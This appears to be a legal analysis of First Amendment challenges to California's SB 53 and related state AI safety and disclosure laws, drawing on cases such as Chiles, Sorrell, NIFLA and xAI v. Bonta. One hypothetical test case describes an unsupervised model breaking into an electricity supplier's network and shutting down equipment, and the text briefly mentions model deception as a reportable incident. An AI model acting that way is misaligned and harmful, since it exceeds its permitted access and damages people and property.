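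*Mak* also shows that a court can make such a comparison. The trial judge told the jury that one of the documents was not technical data if all the information in it was public, and required the government to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the information was not public. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit counted the exclusions in the rules' favour because they kept the restriction from burdening more speech than necessary.

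California could defend the exclusion as neutral because it depends on whether information is available elsewhere, not on its subject. This resembles the location rule in *Austin*, where officials read signs only to learn where the advertised thing was. Judges in copyright cases likewise compare two texts for substantial similarity without favoring either text's topic.

The exclusion poses a more serious difficulty as evidence of the law's purpose. If the legislature had been concerned only with what models do by themselves, it would not have needed to exclude answers that add nothing to public knowledge. Excluding them implies that California was worried about answers that do add something. A developer can use that to support the premise that the law regulates information, even if the comparison with public knowledge is itself neutral.

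A practical reason not to count other foundation models as public sources is that, once one model had given a dangerous answer, every later model that repeated it would otherwise be excused.

A developer who successfully challenged SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information might end up with a heavier burden. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged a federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones because it exempted calls collecting government-backed debts. The Supreme Court found the exemption unconstitutional, removed it and left the ban in place. If a court likewise removed SB 53's exclusion, developers would have to assess risks from answers that anyone can find in a library. An effective challenge would therefore have to target the weapons clause itself, using the exclusion as evidence against it.

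### Lawful activity of the federal government

SB 53's exclusion for federal activity depends on who acts. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed more than 50 people, the risk of those deaths would not count as a catastrophic risk, but it could if a private company's use of the same model caused them.

The exclusion for the federal government's activity is a weak basis for calling the law speaker-based. Military operations and intelligence hacking are mostly not speech, and the exclusion applies whatever message the activity carries. California also has a reason for the exclusion that is unrelated to speech, because the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating the federal government's operations.

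The comparison is closer when a federal laboratory and a private vaccine company ask a model the same questions about a pathogen. Even then, the exclusion would rarely change the developer's duties, because a company that sells its model to the public must still assess the risks from everyone else's use of it.

New York exempts universities that do academic research on AI models, so a company and a university could train identical models that give identical answers, and only the company would have duties. The state could explain the difference by the university's research purpose and lack of commercial deployment, without referring to any message. xAI has challenged exemptions in California's training-data law, and a developer could adapt that argument to New York's exemption.

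### What *Chiles* means for the definition

Kaley Chiles, the counselor in *Chiles v. Salazar*, accepted that Colorado could validly apply its ban on conversion therapy to some practices, such as physical techniques. She challenged the ban only as it applied to her talk therapy. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the important question was whether the law actually regulated speech in her case.

Gorsuch relied on *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state prosecuted a man for disturbing the peace because his jacket bore an obscene slogan against the draft. Most people who disturb the peace do so by conduct, but Cohen had only displayed words. Gorsuch read *Holder* the same way and said it demanded strict scrutiny.

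This approach lets a developer challenge the weapons clause on its own. California could not defend the clause, as it applies to written answers, by pointing out that most of the definition concerns hacking, violence and escape. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have considered the state's purpose and applied less demanding review if it restricted a counselor's speech only as part of regulating medical care. Her approach would help California, whose main purpose is to prevent deaths and economic damage, but the other eight justices rejected it.

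The decision left two other ways to defend the clause. One is the exception for speech integrally related to unlawful conduct, which Gorsuch illustrated with speech promoting the sale of contraband. Chiles's advice lacked a close causal connection to a crime, since her clients could lawfully pursue the changes she discussed with them. A model's words have that connection when they help someone who is building a biological weapon to attack people. The argument is weaker for risk assessments, which developers must make before anyone has committed a crime.

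The other defence, based on Kagan's concurrence, is that the weapons clause favours no opinion about weapons, even if it is content-based. It covers expert instructions whether the model giving them condemns biological warfare or praises it. Kagan wrote that the Court sometimes relaxes its review of content-based laws that are viewpoint-neutral, and cited a recent case in which it declined to apply strict scrutiny to a trademark rule of this kind. But a concurrence by two justices does not displace the majority's general rule.

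### California's best replies

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" to specify which risks a company must manage. The text in AGORA does not list forbidden outputs or require developers to make their models refuse questions. Food companies must similarly plan for certain kinds of contamination, and few people would call that a rule about information just because the plan is a document.

A developer would answer that the law encourages refusals, because refusing is an obvious way to prevent dangerous answers. But the company may choose other safeguards, such as checking customers' identities or limiting access to particular users. The penalties also differ, since Colorado could fine Chiles or take away her licence for what she said, while California can penalise a large developer for failing to publish, report or keep its commitments. These differences make the burden on outputs much smaller,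 although the definition still determines what companies must write about.

**SB 53 covers only large, tangible harm to which a model materially contributes.** A model that offends its users, misleads voters or changes minds meets the definition only if it also contributes to death, injury or property loss on the required scale. In the EU, by contrast, recital 110 mentions the spread of false content itself. *Chiles* gives California some support. Gorsuch distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice suits, in which patients must prove that a professional's breach of duty injured them, and wrote that such demanding proof can leave "breathing room" for protected speech.

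The comparison to malpractice fits some of SB 53's duties better than others. When a company reports that a catastrophic risk has caused harm, there is an injury to investigate. But when it assesses a new model, it has only a foreseeable and material risk to consider, and must estimate what strangers might do with the model's answers. Requiring likely harm still limits the law, but gives less protection than requiring proof of actual injury would.

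**Laws often define dangerous products by what they enable people to do.** States regulate burglary tools because of what burglars can do with them, and federal law regulates chemicals that people can turn into drugs. California could argue that its definition treats AI models the same way. The analogy works better when a model operates equipment or breaks into a computer than when it is dangerous because a person reads and understands its output, as they would a book.

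The Ninth Circuit distinguished ideas from products in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a product liability case. Two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and sued the publisher. The court refused to treat the book's ideas and expression as a product. But it compared aeronautical charts to a compass, because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product. A language model can resemble either the encyclopedia or the chart, depending on what its user asks it to do, so a court could accept the product analogy for part of the definition and reject it for the rest.

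### Three test cases

If a student asks a model why some industrial chemicals are poisonous, and the model repeats what any university textbook explains, the answer is not expert-level assistance in creating a weapon. Even if an assessor thought it was, the public-information exclusion would apply. Someone has to read the answer to reach that conclusion, but it means the developer has no catastrophic risk from that answer to manage. A nervous company might still train its model to refuse basic chemistry questions. The exclusion reduces the incentive to do so, which makes it useful to both the developer and the state.

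Suppose a model coaches a novice through making a chemical weapon capable of injuring hundreds of people. The novice describes each failed attempt, and the model diagnoses the problem and explains what to change. The general principles may all be published, but no publication contains advice about this novice's mistakes, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The advice imparts a specific skill, as in *Holder*, and the model adapts its words to a listener's goals, as Chiles did. A court would probably find the weapons clause content-based in this case.

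If the novice built the weapon, the state could rely heavily on the exception for speech integral to a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer would not concede that. SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. At that point the only "novice" may be an employee running a test, who is not committing a crime, so the exception would not fully explain why the law attaches duties to the model's answers.

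Finally, suppose a company leaves a model unsupervised to finish a long task, and the model breaks into an electricity supplier's network and shuts down equipment, causing $2 billion in property damage. The model's commands are text, but they cause damage because computers carry them out. An investigator can apply the definition by examining the network, the damage and the lack of human supervision. The developer might argue that the public-information exclusion applies because the model used a software flaw that researchers had already published. The better reading is that the risk came from the break-in, not the information, so the exclusion would not apply.

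If the model had instead only explained the flaw to a hacker, the cyberattack clause would not apply, because the hacker would have carried out the attack. SB 53 has no separate clause for expert advice on hacking. California can cite that omission as evidence that, for cyberattacks at least, it chose to regulate a model's actions rather than the information it gives people.

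## Do duties to evaluate models and publish the results add to the exposure?

SB 53 burdens developers through its duties rather than through its definition of catastrophic risk. Most of these duties require a developer to write something and give it to the public or the state. A company's published report is plainly speech, so a challenger to these duties can avoid the difficult arguments about whether training and model weights are speech. The duty to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments is the most exposed, because the summaries combine test results with opinions about future harm. Duties to run tests or avoid false statements are much easier to defend.

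### Six duties and the speech they affect

| Duty | Provision in SB 53 | Speech it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous capabilities | None of its own, but § 22757.12(a)(2) covers how the company assesses capabilities | Very little until someone writes up the results |
| Write and obey a safety framework | § 22757.12(a), with yearly reviews and updates under (b) | The company's account of its policies, and its reasons for changing them |
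| Publish summaries of risk assessments | § 22757.12(c)(2) | Test results and judgements about danger |
| Report confidentially to a state agency | § 22757.12(d) for risks from internal use, § 22757.13(c) for incidents | Statements that only officials read |
| Submit to an outside audit | None | The auditor's findings, and the company's answers to the auditor |
| Make no false statements about risk | § 22757.12(e) | Anything the company says about catastrophic risk, including what it says voluntarily |

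SB 53 does not directly order anyone to test a model. A large developer could hardly write and follow its framework without running tests, but it chooses which tests to run and how often. According to the text in AGORA, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that made no such assessment in a quarter would apparently have nothing to send.

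New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duties but requires more detail in the framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, so they may have to describe events they do not yet understand.

Neither California nor New York requires the yearly outside audits that Illinois's SB 315 will impose on large developers from 2028. California's SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and, when it releases a model, to say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

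Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but does not itself require providers to publish the results. The evaluations must use standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which examiners deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

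### How forcing speech differs from restricting it

Vermont's law in *Sorrell* kept information from people who wanted to use it. Drug sales representatives could not buy doctors' prescribing records, so they lost the chance to tailor their pitches. A disclosure law makes a company supply information that it might prefer to keep to itself. The First Amendment also covers this kind of law, because freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent. A developer that must publish a risk summary can still say everything it wants to, so its objection is to what the state makes it add.

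A disclosure duty makes one step of a legal challenge easier, because a developer has little trouble showing that the duty is content-based. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court reasoned that making people say what they otherwise would not say necessarily changes the content of their speech. It struck down a North Carolina rule that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached charities. A state defending a disclosure duty usually replies that the disclosure is commercial speech, which would bring it under intermediate scrutiny or *Zauderer* review.

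Compelled speech doctrine and *Sorrell* both bear on a state's requirement to test for dangers that it has named. The required tests may produce information that nobody had before, such as whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen. Kennedy wrote in *Sorrell* that creating information is speech, so a developer could argue that the state has forced it to speak about a topic of the state's choosing, even if nobody outside the company reads the results.

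That argument is too broad if it covers every test. Regulators require carmakers to run crash tests and drug companies to run clinical trials, and both produce information about dangers the government chose. A state could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools objected to helping military recruiters on the same terms as other employers. The help included sending emails and posting notices, but the Court held that this compelled speech was incidental to a rule about equal access. A hacking test, in which examiners put a model on a practice network and record whether it breaks into a server, looks much like a crash test. A virology test is less similar because someone has to write the questions and judge the answers, but the developer does not have to endorse anything the model writes.

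California would have more difficulty using *FAIR* to defend published reports. It chose transparency as a lighter form of regulation, so SB 53 regulates little conduct to which the reports could be incidental. The state similarly argued that two climate disclosure laws escaped First Amendment review because they were part of a broader regulatory system. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), concluding that the laws' primary purpose and effect was to compel speech. California would have a stronger argument if SB 53 set safety standards for models and required the reports to check compliance.

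### Notices that the government writes

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), its main recent decision on compelled disclosure, the Supreme Court considered two California requirements for pregnancy clinics, many of which aimed to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, with a telephone number. Unlicensed clinics had to state, on site and in their advertising, that they had no medical licence. The Court held, five to four, that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment.

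Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, refused to apply *Zauderer* to the licensed clinics because their notice concerned services that the state provided and mentioned abortion, which he called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice for unlicensed centres failed even under *Zauderer*, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice imposed a heavy burden. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. Thomas added that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

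SB 53's summaries avoid some of these faults because they concern the developer's own product and the developer can publish them on its website without changing its advertisements. It is less clear whether they are uncontroversial.

*CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) interprets that word in a way that helps the state. Berkeley, California, made shops tell phone buyers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allowed. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, sued, but a divided Ninth Circuit panel refused to block the ordinance. The panel applied *Zauderer* even though the city was not correcting misleading advertisements, and it found each sentence of the notice literally true. Federal rules already required manufacturers to give buyers similar information. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the court acknowledged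 disagreement about the dangers of radiation but found that the notice did not make shops take sides in a "heated political controversy". Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought buyers would take the notice to mean that phones were unsafe.

Later panels were less willing to uphold warnings when the science was disputed. They blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because experts disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI models are. If California required every developer to publish a statement that its model could help people build biological weapons, those rulings would be a serious obstacle. SB 53 does not prescribe any such statement, and a developer who believes the danger is negligible can say so.

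### Reports that ask for an opinion

Letting companies choose their own words did not save two other California laws.

The first, AB 587, made large social media companies report to the attorney general twice a year on their content moderation. A company had to say whether its terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. It also had to give any definitions, explain how it enforced them and provide figures on the posts it had flagged. X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement to file them probably failed strict scrutiny.

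Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that has filed a brief supporting California in the *xAI* appeal, quotes the court's main objection. The objection was that a company would have to recast its practices "into language prescribed by the State" and so take a position on how to treat controversial speech. The judges thought a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech, but that the company's "opinions about and reasons for those policies" were different in kind.

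*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the same court decided three weeks before *X Corp.*, concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The Act required a business to write a report on the risks to children before launching a service they were likely to use. The report had to address, among other things, whether the design could expose children to harmful content, and the business had to make a timed plan for reducing the risks it found. The Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny. To comply, a business would have to form an opinion about which content harms children and act on it. The judges compared this to working as a censor for the state.

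The attorney general could demand the reports but had to keep them confidential, so California argued that the First Amendment did not apply to them. The judges disagreed because the law still forced companies to create the reports.

The procedure in the children's law is uncomfortably close to SB 53's. Under both laws, a company considers what harm its product could cause, decides what to do about it, and writes down its conclusions. California's best argument for distinguishing them is that they address different kinds of harm. A company has to judge the value of speech to decide what children should not read, but not to recognise 50 deaths as a harm. This argument works well for cyberattacks and loss of control, but less well for expert-level help with a weapon, where the danger comes from the information a model provides.

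### Drug prices and greenhouse gases

Two other Ninth Circuit decisions suggest that courts treat reports about a company's own products and operations more leniently. One concerned an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report sharp price increases for certain drugs to a state agency and to explain, among other things, what contributed to them. The agency publishes the information unless it is a trade secret.

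A trial judge struck the law down in February 2024, partly because Oregon had not shown how it would lower drug costs, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in August 2025 in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*. Judge Lucy Koh, joined by Judge Jennifer Sung, treated the reports as commercial speech and held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. In passages quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, Koh reasoned that tests designed for advertising fit poorly with reports that the law requires companies to write. Koh gave more weight to the fact that the reports contained economic information about specific products and had no separate expressive meaning. Judge Carlos Bea dissented because he considered the duty to disclose pricing strategy to be compelled non-commercial speech that failed strict scrutiny.

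PhRMA, the manufacturers' trade group, then asked the Supreme Court for more time to file a petition, and Justice Kagan granted the request on January 12. The nonprofit's brief refers to a pending application there for a stay, which would have suspended the ruling, but the docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026), shows that PhRMA had asked only for the extension. PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in February, asks the justices to hear the case. xAI filed a supporting brief in March, so at least one AI developer sees a connection with its own position.

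On June 22 the Court asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, estimates that the Court does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions filed each term, and takes the request as a sign that the justices are considering the case. They do not appear to have decided by early December whether to hear it. A ruling for PhRMA could remove California's most useful appellate precedent on compelled reports.

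The climate case, originally brought against the California Air Resources Board and now called *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, produced a divided ruling on November 9, 2026, on two statutes. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from other indirect sources, such as suppliers and customers' use of its products. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same figure as in SB 53, to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing about them.

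The Ninth Circuit let California enforce the duties to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, called these disclosures commercial speech because they were facts about a company's own operations and were relevant to investors. She compared them to product warnings. Companies did not have to accept blame, attach moral significance to their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the *Zauderer* standard could apply.

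The duty to report Scope 3 emissions probably fails strict scrutiny. These emissions come from other people's conduct, and the majority considered them too remote from the reporting company's operations and its dealings with investors for the disclosures to count as commercial speech. A company would also have to collect data from its suppliers or rely on estimates such as industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court found neither method accurate enough to justify the duty when less burdensome options existed.

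The risk reports under SB 261 probably fail too. They require companies to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority called the required content "subjective ideological assessments". Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The ruling is preliminary, and a trial judge must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3.

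### Applying the cases to an AI safety report

Suppose that a large developer publishes these four statements about a new model. The last column gives the closest ruling.

| Statement | What it conveys | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "The model completed 14 of 20 tasks in our pathogen test." | A past result about the company's own product | Scope 1 emissions, which California may require companies to report |
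| "This exceeds the threshold of 12 in our framework." | An existing company policy | *X Corp.*, where the court thought existing policies might be commercial speech |
| "We raised the threshold from 10 because the old test was too easy." | A reason for changing the policy | *X Corp.* for the developer, *Stolfi* for the state |
| "With our safeguards in place, we consider the risk of a mass-casualty attack low." | A prediction about what other people will do | SB 261's risk reports, which the Ninth Circuit blocked |

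California has a fairly strong case for requiring companies to publish the test score. The score is a number about a product that the company is about to release, and customers could use it to compare models. Somebody had to choose the tasks and decide what counted as completing them, but measuring emissions requires similar choices.

Whether California can require a company to explain why it changed a threshold is a close question. Section 22757.12(b)(2) requires a justification for material changes, so a company must disclose its reasons as well as its policy, and that kind of requirement troubled the court in *X Corp.* But the same court upheld Oregon's requirement that drug makers explain their price increases. A reason for altering a safety test seems closer to a reason for raising a price than to an opinion about hate speech, though PhRMA's petition makes this comparison less secure.

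The challenger has the stronger argument on prediction. A developer cannot assess a "foreseeable and material risk" without estimating what might happen later. For weapons, that estimate depends on strangers' identities and aims, and on whether they could get the same help elsewhere. Such an estimate combines the uncertainty of SB 261's risk reports with the reliance on third parties that made Scope 3 reporting non-commercial speech.

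The two statutes also require similar documents. SB 261 directs companies to an international framework for climate reports. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described that framework as calling for each company to explain how it "identifies, assesses, and manages climate-related risk". SB 53 requires protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A challenger would compare the two phrases and argue that the state has again made companies give opinions on a contested subject, in categories the state wrote.

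California's best way to distinguish SB 53 from SB 261 is by subject matter. It could argue that SB 261 required businesses to say how a political issue should shape their plans, whereas SB 53 requires a manufacturer to say whether its product is dangerous. Hardly anyone defends biological attacks, and a developer does not have to say anything about how society should respond to AI. But people do disagree, often along political lines, about whether catastrophic AI risk is a serious problem at all, and a developer who thinks it is not must still organise a public report around it.

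SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and choose their own words, whereas the state scripted the clinic notices in *NIFLA*. The freedom to choose words does less to distinguish SB 53 from SB 261 or the laws in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, because companies wrote those reports themselves too. The freedom to set thresholds is a stronger distinction. X Corp. had to explain itself using categories that the state had chosen because they were controversial, while an AI developer can measure its model in whatever terms it finds useful, within the three broad kinds of incident that the statute lists.

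When developers release a model, they commonly publish a system card or model card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Under § 22757.12(c)(3), a developer may put the required information in one of these documents. The legislature also found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The additional burden is therefore small for a company that would have published most of the information anyway, and a document that reassures customers about a product looks more like commercial speech. However, existing practice does not fully answer a claim about compulsion, because a legal requirement prevents a company from dropping an opinion it once volunteered.

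**Redaction.** Under § 22757.12(f), a developer may remove material from published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This reduces the commercial harm of disclosure and keeps dangerous details out of public view. It does not let a developer leave out a judgement simply because it would rather not make one, so it does little for the objection in *X Corp.*

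These features make SB 53 easier to defend than SB 261, but a risk assessment is still a forecast rather than a statement of fact. A court that followed the November ruling closely might uphold the duty in § 22757.12(c)(2)(B) to publish the results of assessments, but still apply strict scrutiny to the duty in (c)(2)(A) to summarise the assessments of risk.

### Reports that stay confidential

Under § 22757.13(f), incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year.

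Confidentiality helps California because the company does not have to say anything to its customers or the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to disclosing its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, in part because only the commission would see them. Businesses file tax returns and reports of workplace injuries, and courts rarely treat these filings as a serious free speech problem. But under *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which binds federal trial judges in California, the First Amendment still applies to a compelled opinion that is kept confidential.

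Secrecy also weakens the argument that a report is commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit accepted emissions figures as commercial speech partly because investors could use them, and Oregon's agency publishes most of what drug makers report. Nobody buys a model that a developer uses only internally, and neither customers nor investors will read the summary the developer sends to the state. California would do better to defend these summaries as ordinary reporting to a regulator than to argue that they help a market work.

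Incident reports are less exposed to a free speech challenge than the internal-use summaries, because they describe past events. Reports made through the state's mechanism under § 22757.13(a) include the date, a short and plain description, whether the incident involved internal use, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Only the reasons require much judgement, and giving them means applying a legal definition to facts. The hardest case is deception by a model, where the developer must decide whether the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

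An American law modelled on Article 55 would be somewhat easier to defend against a free speech challenge because the results would stay with a regulator. Its testing duty would also be fairly easy to defend for hacking and other behaviour that examiners can observe directly. The duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks would be harder to defend, because the EU's concept of those risks extends to disinformation and discriminatory content. A developer would have to decide which lawful speech was harmful and then reduce it, and the Ninth Circuit blocked the children's law for requiring almost the same thing. A legislature that wanted mandatory testing could avoid this problem by combining Article 55's testing duty with California's narrower list of harms.

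### Audits

An audit involves speech by both the developer, which has to answer questions and hand over records, and the auditor, which reaches a conclusion. If the auditor only checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, both are stating facts. California's emissions law similarly requires third parties to vouch for the quality and accuracy of companies' figures, and the November ruling left the Scope 1 and 2 duties in force.

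An auditor's judgment of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is an opinion, but the auditor has agreed to give it for a fee, and the developer remains free to disagree. The audit duty in SB 315 therefore adds less compelled speech than its cost might suggest. A state would create a larger problem if it made a developer publish an unfavourable opinion about its own model as though the developer shared it.

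An audit can also make the developer's other duties more demanding. A company that writes a vague framework risks little if nobody checks it, but an outside auditor may press for precise commitments. A developer could argue that Illinois is using auditors to control what developers write. The claim would be hard to win unless the state told auditors which opinions about risk to accept, either directly or through a standard it had approved.

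### Keeping promises and telling the truth

The duty to follow a published framework regulates conduct, even though the company's own words define what it must do. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a source after promising him confidentiality. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from liability for breaking the promise, since they had chosen to make it. An AI developer could reply that its promise was not voluntary, because SB 53 required it to write a framework. But the statute lets the company choose most of its commitments, and a developer that objects to one can usually revise the framework and explain why.

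The rule against false statements is the only one of the six duties that restricts speech instead of requiring it, so *Sorrell* applies to it more directly. The rule covers only statements about one subject by one group of speakers, so if a developer and a critic publish the same false claim about a model's risks, only the developer breaks the law. In this way the rule resembles Vermont's law, but *Sorrell* left states more freedom to prevent misleading commercial speech.

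Section 22757.12(e) covers only materially false or misleading statements, and exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. That makes most applications easy to defend. If a company tells business customers that its model failed a weapons test when the model passed, it has misled them about a product. But the provision is not limited to sales, and could also apply to a chief executive's testimony against an AI bill or a newspaper column arguing that fears of catastrophe are overblown. Courts protect false statements in political debate much more strongly than false advertising. A developer penalized for the column would therefore have a good case that the rule was unconstitutional as applied to the column, even if it remained valid for sales material.

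## What has litigation over AI disclosure laws shown so far?

No court is known to have ruled on the triggers in SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and it is unclear whether anyone has sued over them. A July 2026 Transformer report on the threat *xAI v. Bonta* poses to all three laws mentioned no direct suit against any of them. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027 and Illinois's framework duty begins in 2028, so developers have had little reason to challenge those two laws yet.

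*xAI v. Bonta* is the closest any case has come to challenging SB 53's publishing duties. In it, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, a California law on training data. The case can settle which First Amendment test applies when a state makes a developer publish information about its model. Because AB 2013 applies regardless of what a model can do, the case cannot settle whether a definition based on expert-level help with a weapon is content-based.

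### What AB 2013 requires

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, publicly available to Californians. The first deadline was January 1, 2026, and the law also covers systems released since the start of 2022, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

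The summary must cover twelve topics, most of which take only a few words or a number. A developer must state who owns the data sets or where they came from, what types of data and roughly how many data points they contain, and when it collected and first used them. It must also state whether it bought or licensed them, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and whether it used synthetic data. The developer must give reasons as well as facts when it explains how the data sets further the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified them.

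Companies' disclosures have so far been broad. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

| | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of publicly available generative AI systems, whatever their size | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
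| What they publish | Facts about training data, with some reasons | A safety framework, test results and summaries of risk assessments |
| Exemptions | Systems used solely for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity | No class of developer, though the definition of catastrophic risk has exclusions |
| Confidential material | No procedure for withholding it, according to xAI | Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive details |
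| Penalty | None of its own, but the state could probably sue under its Unfair Competition Law | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

### xAI's free speech claims

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It claimed that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, that the law is too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment. The free speech claim has two parts, set out in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

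xAI argues that AB 2013 is content-based because it compels developers to disclose specific information about their models. It cites *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp.*, the decisions on fundraisers, pregnancy clinics and social media reports. If compelling specific information were enough to trigger strict scrutiny, almost any required disclosure would be subject to it, including a list of ingredients. xAI therefore has to show that its summaries are not commercial speech, or that something else about the law calls for stricter review.

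xAI calls the exemptions in California's disclosure law "proxies for viewpoint discrimination" because developers of security, aviation and military systems can keep their data secret while developers of creative-writing models must disclose theirs. But the exemptions depend on what a system is for. Military use and creative writing are not opposing views on a question, and a developer of either kind of model could hold any opinion about its data. At most, xAI has shown that California treats some subjects or uses differently from others.

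xAI also argued from the law's purpose. It quoted a legislative analysis that described training data as "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and said that California was trying to change what models say by exposing what went into them. It then took the sentence in which Kennedy had condemned Vermont's law in *Sorrell* and put AB 2013 in Vermont's place. The weakness is in the evidence. Vermont's legislature wrote its objections to drug marketing into the act, whereas xAI had to look for California's motive in committee papers. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the statute does not require developers to report on bias at all.

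Some of xAI's other arguments would help California defend SB 53. The company says consumers learn far more from reports by developers or outside testers than from descriptions of training data, and gives its own model cards as an example. It also complains that AB 2013 does not make developers warn the public about dangers. SB 53 requires roughly the kind of information that xAI says is missing. xAI could still challenge SB 53, but California could quote these statements to show that safety reports are useful.

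### The order of March 4, 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for the Central District of California, first held that xAI could sue before anyone had tried to penalise it. His reason was that California had declined to rule out enforcement, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law*. The same reasoning could let a developer challenge SB 53 without first breaking it.

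xAI had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case continues. To get one it had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. Bernal refused. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on a legal blog, reproduces much of his reasoning.

Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, even though they do not advertise anything, because they give people information they can use to choose among competing models. For example, someone who needs medical answers may want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He accepted that some people might choose a model based on the political slant of its data, but considered that one of many possible reasons.

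When considering the law's purpose, he noted that the phrase about biased data came from a labour federation's arguments for the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Nothing in the wording suggested a plan to control what models say. A challenger to SB 53 could at least quote that act's own findings as evidence of its purpose.

Bernal then chose *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test for commercial speech, over *Zauderer*. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's wider use of *Zauderer* in *CTIA v. Berkeley*, the phone radiation case.

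Applying *Central Hudson*, the judge found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not a likelihood. He was not persuaded that the summaries would be useless to all consumers. He left open whether later evidence might show that they have little value, or that California had demanded more than it needed. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A developer with detailed evidence about its own data might therefore do better before the same judge.

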